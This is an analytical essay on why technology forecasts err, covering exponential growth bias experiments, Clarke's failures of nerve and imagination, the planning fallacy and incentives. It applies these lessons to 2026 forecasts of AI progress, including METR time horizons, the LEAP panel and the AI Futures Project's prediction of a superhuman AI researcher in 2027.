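Exponential growth bias is the tendency to underestimate how large a quantity becomes when it grows by a constant percentage. In 1975, Wagenaar and Sagaria published what was probably the first experiment on it. They showed people the start of an exponential series, as numbers or as a graph, and asked them to continue it by intuition. According to Timmers and Wagenaar's *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, when each step multiplied the series by $e^{b}$, most people answered roughly as if it multiplied by $e^{\beta b}$, where $\beta$ was about 0.2 for numbers and 0.04 for graphs.

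One of their illustrations is the series 3, 7, 20, 55, 148 for the years 1971 to 1975. The correct value for 1980 is 22,026. Someone with a $\beta$ of 0.2 would predict about 400, too low by a factor of 55. That series nearly triples every year, so it exaggerates the problem. But the same person would also perceive a technology growing by 41% a year as growing by only about 7%.

Wagenaar and Timmers found that giving people more data didn't improve their extrapolations of exponential growth (*Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data*). In *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs*, Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022) tested 521 people and found that they extended straight lines accurately and with little bias, so their errors with exponential growth don't come from a general inability to read graphs.

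These subjects were guessing quickly. In *Exponential-Growth Bias and Lifecycle Consumption*, Levy and Tasoff gave 569 American adults from a nationally representative panel a week to answer ten questions, let them use any tools they liked, and paid them up to 80 cents for each accurate answer. In one question, $100 grows by 10% per period for 20 periods. The right answer is $673. A person who ignores compounding adds $10 each period and gets $300.

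Levy and Tasoff described each person by a number $\alpha$, which is 1 for someone who compounds correctly and 0 for someone who ignores compounding altogether. At a growth rate of $i$ over $T$ periods, the person expects each dollar to become

$(1+\alpha i)^{T} + (1-\alpha)\,iT$

The median $\alpha$ was 0.53, which gives about $375 in the example. A third of the subjects had an $\alpha$ of zero, only 4% were fully correct, and education made no difference. About three-quarters correctly answered a question with a single period, so most understood what an interest rate was but made mistakes with compounding.

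If a technology has 1% of its market and its share grows by 41% a year, it will have 64% after twelve years. By the same formula, the median subject would expect about 13%, and someone who ignores compounding would expect 6%. The bias matters much less at low growth rates. With 5% growth over 20 periods, even someone who ignores compounding would guess only 25% too low.

The bias also seems to affect people's finances. *Exponential Growth Bias and Household Finance* (Stango and Zinman, 2009) used American household surveys from 1977 and 1983 that asked people to estimate a loan's interest rate from its repayments. According to Levy and Tasoff, 98% of the answers were too low. The households with larger errors borrowed more and saved less, even after Stango and Zinman allowed for many other differences between households. This correlation doesn't prove that the bias caused the debts.

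#### Can people correct it?

*Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (Lammers, Crusius and Gast, 2020) reports three online experiments run in March 2020, when American coronavirus cases were doubling about every three days. In the first, people recalled the case numbers for the previous five days. They put the early numbers too high and the late ones too low, and underestimated the growth by 46%. In the second, a three-sentence warning about this mistake made people's estimates of past growth less linear.

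The third experiment is the most relevant to forecasting. Everyone learned the current number of cases and the doubling time, and predicted the number 15 days later. Half first made four intermediate guesses, three days apart. Their final estimates were 173% higher than those of people who predicted the final number directly.

Other changes in presentation help too. Timmers and Wagenaar showed students falling series instead of rising ones, and the median $\beta$ rose to between 0.5 and 0.65. In *Intuition and exponential growth*, Schonger and Sele (2021) compared two groups of just over 110 students each and found a much smaller bias when the students were given growth as a doubling time instead of a rate. In *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, 122 people judged graphs of epidemics and did worst when the vertical axis had an ordinary scale instead of a logarithmic one. But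 showing people the curve may not be enough. Levy and Tasoff put a graph of the growth under a second set of questions for 185 of their subjects, and it had no effect.

Higher estimates aren't always more accurate, though. Cases that double every three days grow 32-fold in 15 days, but American case counts rose only about threefold in the first half of April, because people had started staying at home. Anyone who had learned to compound correctly, and did nothing else, would have forecast far too many cases.

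#### Do professional forecasters have it?

*Exponential growth bias* in the simple sense is a poor explanation for two decades of low solar projections, because energy analysts have spreadsheets and few would get a compound-interest problem wrong. The 6% of Levy and Tasoff's subjects who reported using an online calculator had a median $\alpha$ of 0.96.

But a calculator can't fix every mistake. *Misperception of Exponential Growth* distinguishes errors of arithmetic from errors of understanding, and reports that people greatly overestimate how accurate their answers are. Professionals may be most vulnerable when they decide whether a result is believable. A modeller whose spreadsheet shows solar capacity rising 30-fold may conclude that the model is broken and add a limit. This would explain the caps and floors in energy models, but that explanation is a guess, since the experiments tested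 ordinary people and students.

The bias also predicts the wrong direction of error for cost forecasts. When Levy and Tasoff asked about assets that shrank by a constant percentage, twice as many answers were too low as too high, because people who subtract the same amount each time get close to zero too soon. A forecaster who made this mistake would overestimate how fast the cost of solar panels would fall, but most forecasters underestimated it.

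### Present defects, fixed costs and familiar uses

Critics usually attribute the low cost and adoption forecasts to three other habits. Forecasters judge a technology by its present defects, as Stoll did with the internet. They assume its price won't change, as the people who expected 900,000 mobile phones apparently did. Or they consider only the uses it already has, as Chanute did when he thought aeroplanes would be good for sport and scouting but not for commerce.

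In each case the forecaster assumes that something important will stay the same. These things tend to change together, because a lower price attracts new users, who find new uses and give manufacturers a reason to fix the defects. strategy+business' *Why Don’t We Anticipate Hockey Sticks?* describes how this happened with American cars in the 1910s and 1920s. Assembly lines made cars cheaper, while petrol stations, dealers and car loans made them easier to buy and own. A forecast that allowed for cheaper production but not for the loans would still have been too low.

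That article is an opinion piece and doesn't test its explanation against technologies that disappointed. The opposite rule, that engineers will always fix the defects, has also often failed. The defects of the small aeroplanes of 1946 kept most families from ever buying one. A more useful question is whether a defect was already shrinking when the forecaster wrote. Reactor costs were rising in 1970, whereas the computer chips that lighter phones would need had been improving for years by 1980.

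### Clarke's failures of nerve and imagination

The science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke proposed the best-known classification of overly pessimistic forecasts. In his 1962 book *Profiles of the Future*, he called it a failure of nerve when someone has all the relevant facts but can't see that they point to an inescapable conclusion.

Most of Clarke's examples concern space travel. In 1926 Professor A. W. Bickerton argued that nobody could send a projectile to the Moon, because nitroglycerine contains only a tenth of the energy needed to lift its own weight out of the Earth's gravity. But the fuel doesn't have to leave the Earth. A rocket can burn it at low altitude and pass the energy on to the payload, so Bickerton's figure implied only that each pound of payload would need at least ten pounds of explosive. In 1941 the Canadian astronomer J. W. Campbell calculated that a rocket would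 have to weigh a million tons at take-off to carry one pound to the Moon and back. Clarke put the correct figure at roughly one ton, and better calculations than Campbell's had been in print for years. Campbell's mathematics was sound, but he had assumed a wasteful route and acceleration so slow that the rocket used most of its fuel overcoming gravity.

A failure of imagination, in Clarke's terms, happens when a forecaster handles the known facts correctly but doesn't allow for a future discovery. The philosopher Auguste Comte wrote in 1835 that people could never learn what the stars are made of. A few decades later, astronomers were finding out by splitting starlight into its colours. Ernest Rutherford, a leading expert on the structure of the atom, mocked people who expected to harness its energy. He died in 1937, shortly before other scientists discovered that uranium atoms can split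 and set off a chain reaction.

Clarke found failures of imagination more forgivable, and they are also harder to detect. A critic can look for a failure of nerve immediately by checking whether the forecaster's argument conflicts with something already published. Newcomb's claim that an engine failure must be fatal conflicted with thousands of glides. Nobody could have shown Comte's mistake this way in 1835.

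Clarke also claimed that anything theoretically possible "will be achieved in practice" if people want it enough. His examples can't support this, since he chose them mainly from things that people had called impossible and then did. The claim has no deadline, and if something never arrives, he could say that people didn't want it enough. He sometimes judged forecasts harshly, too. In December 1945 Vannevar Bush, who had directed American wartime science, told the Senate that a 3,000-mile missile able to hit a chosen city was "impossible for many years". Clarke counted this forecast as part of the greatest failure of nerve in history, although the Soviet Union first flew an intercontinental missile successfully in August 1957, almost twelve years later, which is arguably many years.

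### Trends, demonstrations and plans

Forecasters who overestimate growth often extend a recent growth rate without asking what sustains it. Part of the growth in internet traffic in 1995 and 1996 came from people moving to the web for the first time, and many people mistook this one-time increase for a trend. Nuclear forecasters made the same mistake with electricity demand. Extending a percentage growth rate avoids exponential growth bias, but the resulting forecast can still be wrong by a larger factor than one made by drawing a straight line.

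Other forecasters treat a demonstration as if it were almost a product. A demonstration has to work only a few times, in conditions that the engineers choose. Suppose a driverless car completes 99% of trips without trouble. It will get through a ten-trip demonstration about 90% of the time, but a service that uses the same car for 150,000 rides a week would have trouble on about 1,500 of them. Reducing that number to a handful may take far longer than building the demonstration car. This mistake seems to explain much of the error in the driverless-car forecasts of the 2010s, although nobody has isolated its effect in an experiment.

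Experiments have found evidence of the planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how long one's own project will take even when similar projects have usually run late. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky named it in 1979. In a 1994 study by Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross, 37 psychology students predicted when they would finish their theses. On average they expected to need 34 days, or 49 if everything went as badly as it could. They took an average of 56 days, and fewer than a third finished by the date they had predicted.

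Kahneman and Tversky explain the planning fallacy by saying that planners imagine the steps of their own project and ignore how long comparable projects took. In another of the 1994 experiments, people who predicted when somebody else would finish were too pessimistic. The fallacy therefore applies much better to a car maker's announcement about its own driverless car, or a utility's first estimate for its own reactor, than to an outsider's forecast of a whole industry.

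### Incentives and institutions

A forecaster may also have good reasons to publish a forecast that isn't a best guess. A company that promises a product soon can raise money and recruit engineers now, while any penalty for missing the date comes later, if at all. Scientists who need a large budget have a similar reason to promise medical benefits within ten or fifteen years.

Incentives are hard to separate from honest optimism. In 2002 Bent Flyvbjerg and colleagues compared the forecast and actual costs of 258 transport projects and found that about nine in ten had cost more than planned. The overruns had not shrunk over 70 years. Flyvbjerg argued that planners would have learned from honest mistakes, so they were probably understating costs to get projects approved. But some of the same pattern could arise without dishonesty if officials chose the projects that looked cheapest, since those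 would tend to have the most optimistic estimates. Journalists make a similar selection when they report the boldest predictions about a technology.

Other institutions, such as the energy agency, may have reasons to be cautious. Analysts also risk less by staying close to the consensus, since many others will be wrong too if it fails. The magazine strategy+business suggests that people generally suffer more for being too optimistic than for being too cautious. That may be true of a government analyst, but probably not of someone founding a company.

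Incentives therefore help explain why sellers and public agencies often err in opposite directions, but they don't explain why the energy agency's forecasts were too low for solar panels and too high for carbon capture, since the same governments relied on both.

| Habit or pressure | Case | Direction of error | Evidence for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding a constant amount when growth is proportional | Level annual additions of solar power | Too low | Experiments, though not on energy analysts |
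| Judging by present defects | Stoll on the internet | Too low | Inferred afterwards |
| Holding cost fixed | 900,000 mobile phones | Too low | Inferred afterwards |
| Considering only today's uses | Chanute on commercial flying | Too low | Inferred afterwards |
| Extending a recent rate | Traffic doubling every 100 days | Too high | Inferred afterwards |
| Treating a demonstration as a product | Most Lyft rides driverless by 2021 | Too high | Inferred afterwards |
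| Planning fallacy | First cost estimates for reactors | Cost too low, so progress over-predicted | Experiments on completion times |
| Incentive to promise | A million Tesla robotaxis in 2020 | Too high | Inferred afterwards |
| Institutional caution | The energy agency's renewables forecasts | Too low | Inferred afterwards |

### A bias, or a reasonable rule that failed?

A critic can use this table to explain any miss, by saying that a forecaster who guessed too low didn't understand exponential growth and one who guessed too high extended a trend without thinking. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) uses the first explanation when it suggests that AI "may be another example of humanity not understanding the exponential function". It also extends a seven-month doubling time to 2030 and arrives at AI about 5,000 times as capable as GPT-4, a model from 2023,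 while cautioning that the trend may not apply to real-world tasks. That extrapolation needs about twelve doublings, so it could itself be an example of extending a trend without thinking.

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted an S-curve to METR's time horizons and concluded that the inflection point had already passed. Foundation for American Innovation's *Empiricists vs. Extrapolators* (2026) calls this an amusing case of "exponential blindness" and points out that OpenAI and Anthropic released models that continued the trend on the same day. METR's estimate for Anthropic's model was well above the earlier trend. But Ge and colleagues had considered exponential growth, not overlooked it, and rejected it on the basis of a fitted curve. Curves fitted to early data often flatten too soon. Their stated aim was to show that forecasts of exponential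 growth are fragile, not to make a rigorous forecast of their own.

The habits that produce low forecasts also produce correct ones when a technology stalls. Someone who judged Iridium's satellite phones by their price in 1998 was right to expect few customers. Assuming that costs will stay the same works for most technologies. Take-offs seem to be rare, so someone who never predicts one will usually be right, and will be badly wrong only about the few cases that later generations remember. One of those misses doesn't show that the person reasoned badly.

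Better evidence comes from changing how a problem is presented without changing the information in it. A reasonable rule should give the same forecast whether growth is stated as a rate or as a doubling time, and whether or not the forecaster writes down intermediate steps. Subjects in the pandemic experiments failed this test, which is why it is fair to call exponential growth bias a bias. Researchers could give professional forecasters the same test, using technologies whose outcomes are still unknown.

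Revisions are informative too. Suppose a technology has a 10% chance of reaching 64% of its market and a 90% chance of stopping at 2%, so that the average forecast is 8.2%. Good news would raise the chance of success to 20% and the forecast to 14.4%. Bad news would lower them to 5% and 5.1%. For the original 10% to be right, bad news must be twice as likely as good news, and the expected revision is then exactly zero:

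$\tfrac{1}{3}(14.4 - 8.2) + \tfrac{2}{3}(5.1 - 8.2) = 0$

If an outsider can regularly predict which way a forecaster's next revision will go, the forecaster is neglecting available information. Buckley once correctly predicted the direction of a revision to the energy agency's renewables forecast. A long run of past upward revisions is weaker evidence of this neglect, because any technology that eventually succeeds will have produced mostly good news.

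Repeated contests offer a similar test. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes how the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt asked professional forecasters in 2021 to predict AI scores on two benchmarks. Their predictions were much too low, and forecasters underestimated progress again in his follow-up contest for 2023. People who had seen the first result had reason to adjust, so a second miss in the same direction is some evidence of bias. But two contests are a small sample, and they may not have been independent.

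If we had forecasters' stated probabilities, we could tell in more cases whether they judged badly. If they give each of 200 young technologies a 10% chance of take-off and about 20 take off, their rule was reasonable, even if those 20 forecasts look foolish later. They were too pessimistic if 60 take off, and too optimistic if only two do.

None of this would show whether forecasters privately expected something different from what they published. For that, researchers would need internal estimates, or forecasts the same people made with money at stake on their accuracy. General Electric's engineers, for example, reportedly expected to lose money on the first turnkey reactor, whose price misled the utilities.

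## What the record suggests about current judgments of AI progress

In spring 2026, experts on the LEAP panel gave about a 20% chance that AI would outperform top professionals at nearly all office work by 2039, a figure derived from the medians in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) gave a 35–65% chance in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI would be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. They belong to the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research in 2027. New evidence in the six months between the forecasts explains some of the difference, but most of it probably reflects how the two groups think about trends.

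### Is AI still in its slow early phase?

Nobody can be sure, because nobody knows what level AI will eventually reach, and the answer also differs from one measure to another.

AI has left the phase of slow early growth on benchmarks. At the end of 2025, the best model had a 50% time horizon of about five hours on METR's software tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by November 2026, recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

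Revenue is harder to place on a growth curve because its ceiling is unknown. Workers worldwide earn very roughly $57 trillion a year. If AI companies can eventually collect 5% of that, the $30.4 billion in annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025 was about 1% of the ceiling. If the ceiling is $200 billion, it was about 15%.

Use of AI at work varies widely. The pseudonymous commenter Grendel1209 (2026), in *Grendel1209's Shortform*, reads OpenAI's internal data as showing that its researchers' use of coding agents has risen about 900% since July. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that some of those researchers run up bills of $23,000 a day. Ordinary companies are much further behind. Cunningham (2025), in *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth*, cites European figures showing that 75% of large euro-area firms used AI but fewer than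 a quarter of employees used it regularly. Those figures are more than a year old, and regular use has surely risen since.

Economists mostly have forecasts of AI's effect on economic output, not an agreed measurement. Cunningham lists 14 from 2023 to 2025, most of which put AI's contribution to annual growth between 0.1 and 1.5 percentage points. The lowest, by Daron Acemoglu, is 0.07 points. The highest comes from a model that produces growth of 30% a year by 2035, though its lead author has said he doesn't expect this. The Penn Wharton Budget Model, an American research group, expects AI's contribution to peak at 0.2 points in 2032. An effect that small couldn't be distinguished from the normal revisions to growth figures, so output could look like a slow early phase for a long time whether or not a take-off is coming.

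### What the two groups expect

The LEAP survey ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. It defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a commercially available system that beats the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming this happens, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median was 2047.

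People often quote 2050 as the experts' date, but that date leaves out the 20% chance that the panel never agrees this century. Multiplying the two answers gives a 20% chance by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so the chance reaches 50% in the late 2050s. This is only approximate, because it combines medians from two questions. The panel might also agree some years after the event happens.

The panel's forecasts of METR's 80% time horizon are easier to check. The best model's horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the experts' median forecast for the end of the year was 3.4 hours. On 8 May, with the survey still open, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model. The experts gave even odds that the horizon would reach eight hours by 2030, while the superforecasters gave even odds that it would do so by 2028.

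The AI Futures Project mainly forecasts when there will be a "superhuman AI researcher", roughly the point at which a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than do without AI. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish member of the group, gave a 50% chance of reaching that point before 2029. By 10 November, all the forecasters thought it would probably happen in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown.

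Their main reason was a report published five days earlier, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues inferred from this that AI had sped up progress 1.7 times. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of that below 4%.

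### The case that forecasts are still too low

The time horizon has grown faster than most people expected, and its growth rate has risen. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives the doubling times for models up to the end of 2025. The figure for November 2026 comes from *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), as Faisal reports it. The last two rows show the implicit forecasts of LEAP's median expert.

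| Trend or forecast | Doubling time | Growth in one year |
|---|---|---|
| METR, models since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| METR, models since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| METR, models since 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold |
| METR, November 2026 | 3.6 months | 10-fold |
| LEAP experts, April to December 2026 | 7 months | 3.2-fold |
| LEAP experts, end of 2026 to end of 2030 | About 3 years | 1.2-fold |

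The experts expected growth to roughly follow the trend since 2019 for the rest of 2026, although more recent data already showed faster growth. They expected growth to nearly stop after that. If the 80% horizon has doubled every 3.6 months since May, it passed eight hours in early October and will reach about 14 hours by the end of the year. The year-end forecast would then be too low by a factor of 4 after eight months. Some experts may have doubted that METR would keep measuring, which would partly excuse their 2030 forecast but not their December one.

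The doubling time also holds up fairly well to criticism. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for the uncertainty in how long tasks take people and found that the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons were much less certain, and a systematic error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 either way. METR's January suite had 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of them.

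Some doublings may be easier than others, though. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. That makes some of the growth after GPT-4, which had a horizon of about four minutes, less impressive than it looked. But it isn't a reason to dismiss the past year's growth, from five hours to about forty, which was well outside the easy range.

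Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, accepts that extrapolation works well for abilities AI already has, but objects to using it to decide which abilities AI will gain. In 2013 the Oxford researchers Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne expected computers to be most productive where a programmer could specify every step. A few years later a popular book described AI as a machine for making predictions. The computer scientist Andrew Ng's 2016 table of what AI could do did not include programming, mathematics or answering questions.

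Acemoglu's growth forecast is Erdil's main recent example. It multiplies several estimates together, and Erdil's version goes as follows. Language models could affect about 20% of tasks, and companies would find it worthwhile to automate 23% of those. On each of these tasks they would save about 30% of the labour, which is half the cost, so the task gets 15% cheaper. The gain in productivity is then

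$0.20 \times 0.23 \times \left(\dfrac{1}{0.85} - 1\right) \approx 0.8\%$

over ten years, close to Acemoglu's published 0.71%. The first number came from a study of what language models could affect in 2023, and the second from a study of computer vision. If both doubled, the answer would quadruple. The forecast therefore holds fixed exactly the things that have been changing, as the people who forecast 900,000 mobile phones apparently did with price.

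Erdil instead reasons from the human brain. Evolution found the brain's learning algorithm with at most $10^{45}$ operations, a limit he takes from thermodynamics, and AI developers have used at most about $10^{30}$. If the number needed to find an equally good algorithm is equally likely to fall at any power of ten in between, a thousandfold increase in developers' total by 2030 would cover 3 of the 15 powers, giving a 20% chance of finding one. Erdil halves this to 10% to allow for uncertainty, though he thinks the true figure is higher. The upper limit is extremely loose, and lowering it to $10^{40}$ would raise the 20% to 30%. The method helps show that human-level AI by 2030 isn't absurd, but its numbers shouldn't be taken very seriously.

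### The case that they are too high

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the author and investor Ramez Naam argues that forecasters have confused test results with performance on real work. He uses data that OpenAI and Google have published about tasks their own employees give to AI. The longest tasks that AI completes with 80% success take a person about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. To get a comparable test result, he estimates each model's METR time horizon from its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one number. These estimates are 33 and 41 times longer, or roughly nine and six hours. The *AI 2027* forecast was more than 110 times too high for both companies.

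Kinniment and colleagues also found that models were weak at some tasks that a computer can't grade. They asked models to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Models did improve at designing tests, from "clearly below" the bar a year earlier to "borderline above the bar" for Anthropic's Opus 5.5. The study had few tasks of this kind, so it is weak evidence of how fast models' judgment is improving.

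In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two with the highest ECI scores, met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

A plausible reason is that developers train models by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts and is easiest when a computer can check the answer. Epoch AI found that the recent acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where checking is easy, and warned that it may not extend to other areas. METR (2026) writes of its own tests that anything a computer can grade can also become training material, so it's hard to build an automatically graded test that doesn't overstate real-world performance.

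### Replies to Naam

A constant gap between tests and work would only delay things. If the horizon at work were always 1/33 of the horizon on tests, and both doubled every 3.6 months, work would lag by

$3.6 \times \log_2 33 \approx 18 \text{ months}$

Naam's more important claim is that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon rose much more slowly than the projections did from June to October. He estimates that the test horizon was 26.7 hours on 1 September, 133 times OpenAI's figure for real work.

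One objection he lists is that the ECI might not be the ideal measure, and the critics seem to be right about this. At one doubling every 3.6 months, METR's 80% horizon would have grown from 3.1 hours in May to only about 6.5 hours by September. That would make the gap about 32-fold, which is still big, but there is much less reason to think it is growing quickly.

A second objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of the other two companies. Naam uses hardly any Anthropic data because the company has published less. Grendel1209 replies that OpenAI's models aren't that far behind, so a twofold speed-up at Anthropic should be accompanied by a visible speed-up at OpenAI. OpenAI's researchers are changing about eight times as much code as before, but the number of experiments each one runs has nearly levelled out. This is decent evidence against a large speed-up at OpenAI, and weaker evidence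 against one at Anthropic.

The third objection is that some tasks are impossible. Suppose 15% of the tasks employees hand over can't be done by anyone, perhaps because the request is confused. To finish 80% of all tasks, a model must then finish 94% of the possible ones. If its 50% horizon on possible tasks is five times its 80% horizon, and success falls with length along METR's usual logistic curve, it can manage this only on tasks up to a fifth as long as its 80% horizon. If 20% of tasks were impossible, it couldn't reach 80% at any length. Naam's figure for OpenAI is adjusted, so it may already allow for some impossible tasks.

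The size of the gap also depends on the success rate chosen. Udinmwen reports that OpenAI's agents finish 46% of research tasks that take people two to four hours, so their 50% horizon at work is probably around two hours. On METR's tasks it is about forty hours, which makes the gap a factor of 20 rather than 33. Difficulty also depends on the kind of task, not just its length. The agents succeed at 79% of checks on training runs but at 25% of complex programming tasks involving the software that runs the models.

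METR never claimed that its horizons measured ordinary work. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the human times come from people new to the task, who are slower than an employee who knows the project. METR also expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across economically valuable tasks. Naam's comparison is therefore a good criticism of people who use the chart to predict when jobs will be automated, but a poor criticism of the chart itself.

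OpenAI's own announcements show how easily the two get mixed up. In September, *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern" that could carry out well-defined tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The 46% figure comes from a November 2026 OpenAI post with the same main title. Both claims can be true, because a system can do some tasks that take days and still fail at half of those that take an afternoon.

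### Solar panels, reactors and driverless cars

AI spreads somewhat like solar panels. Companies can buy it gradually, and no single permit or building site holds up the whole industry. Solar also had a feedback loop in which higher sales lowered costs, which raised sales further. AI may have a stronger loop if models speed up the research that produces better models. But solar's loop didn't accelerate its percentage growth. Annual additions grew by about 50% a year in the 2000s and 28% a year afterwards, which was still faster than forecasters expected.

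Falling midday prices eventually slowed solar's growth, and shortages of chips, electricity, investment or tasks with checkable answers could slow AI's. A more basic difference is that installed solar panels produce electricity, whereas a model with a longer time horizon produces nothing until somebody uses it. The solar record is therefore more relevant to AI revenue than to AI benchmarks.

Nuclear forecasts were most wrong at the most visible point of the boom, when forecasters were extrapolating from orders years before anyone knew what the reactors would cost. The closest equivalent in AI is METR's estimate of a twofold speed-up, because readers cannot see most of the evidence that METR found most informative, which Anthropic redacted. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. AI forecasters do learn of their errors sooner, because a new model takes months,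 while a reactor took most of a decade.

The other parallel is political. Lifland and colleagues assume no deliberate slowdown, though they call for one. A forecast of what will actually be running in 2027 has to include the chance that they or others succeed in bringing one about.

Driverless cars worked in demonstrations long before they were reliable enough to carry the public. This comparison fits AI assistants badly because an office worker can check a model's output before using it, so a model that finishes half its tasks is still valuable, unlike a car that finishes half its trips. The comparison fits the superhuman AI researcher much better, because by definition the company would no longer need anyone to check its work.

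### Checking the forecast of 2027

The forecast of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 has a date and a reasonably clear definition, so it can be scored. But it is conditional, so a miss won't count against it if governments or companies slow development on purpose.

Next comes the length of the trend. Lifland and colleagues use a speed-up due to AI of 1.7 times in November, and in one version of the model also 1.2 times in May. That is a steep rise, but METR's range for the total speed-up was 1.3 to 3. If AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration on a logarithmic scale, the part due to AI lies between

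$1.3^{0.8} \approx 1.2 \quad\text{and}\quad 3^{0.8} \approx 2.4$

At the low end, nothing has changed since May.

The group's methods give dates from February 2027 to the middle of 2028, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. One method extends Anthropic's own chart of how much research it has automated, another uses employees' reports of how much AI helps them, and the main model keeps only the runs that match METR's estimate. If Anthropic is an unusual company, or its staff overestimate how much their tools help, most of these dates would shift together. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, stresses that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. That is some evidence that acceleration will continue, but utilities in 1967 also hadn't seen most of the bottlenecks they later faced.

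A more serious problem is that the measure may not track the thing being forecast. METR's finding of faster progress relies partly on the ECI, a benchmark index. A superhuman researcher also needs what the AI Futures Project calls research taste, the ability to choose which experiments are worth running. In the February 2027 result, the typical run assumes that AI already had the taste of a median researcher in September 2026. Two months later, METR's staff found no useful test designs among those the models had produced. Designing tests is only one kind of research, but it's the kind METR knows best.

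OpenAI, which has a reason to be optimistic because it wants to build such systems, aims to have an automated AI researcher working under human supervision by March 2028. Lifland and colleagues expect a more capable system even sooner. Companies have usually set their AI targets too early, although OpenAI reached its intern goal on time by its own measurements.

Some made-up numbers show how much these checks could matter. Suppose there is a 70% chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 if METR's central estimate is right and judgment keeps up with programming, and a 10% chance otherwise. Someone who thinks the first case has a probability of 40% should give the forecast

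$0.4 \times 0.7 + 0.6 \times 0.1 = 34\%$

Someone who gives it 80% gets 58%, which is about what the group seems to believe. The first person still considers 2027 a real possibility, and a one-in-three chance of something this consequential would justify a lot of preparation.

### Why the record cannot supply a date

We can't tell from the history of solar panels or reactors whether the right weight is 40% or 80%. We face the same difficulty if we apply past errors to the LEAP panel's conditional median of 2050, which is 24 years away.

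| Past forecast | Error in the waiting time | Same error applied to 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers in 2022 on AI that proves important theorems | Almost 4 times too long | 2032 |
| Brin on driverless cars for ordinary people | 1.6 times too short | 2064 |
| Collins on gene tests in ordinary medicine | At least 2.4 times too short | 2084 or later |
| Interwar enthusiasts on an aeroplane for every family | Has not happened | No date |

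Averaging these cases would be meaningless because they aren't a random sample and some resemble AI more than others. But they do suggest that the panel's middle range, 2039 to 2065, is too narrow. Panels forecasting AI test scores a year or more ahead have repeatedly guessed too low, so a forecaster who starts from LEAP's next time-horizon median should probably raise it. LEAP's definition of AGI includes price, every office occupation and most of the tasks in each, so that correction doesn't carry over to AGI forecasts.

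To predict a date, a forecaster has to decide which row of the table AI at work most resembles, and that takes evidence about AI. The most useful evidence would be a longer record of how well models exercise judgment. METR's comparison of their judgment in designing tests so far covers only this year's models and last year's.
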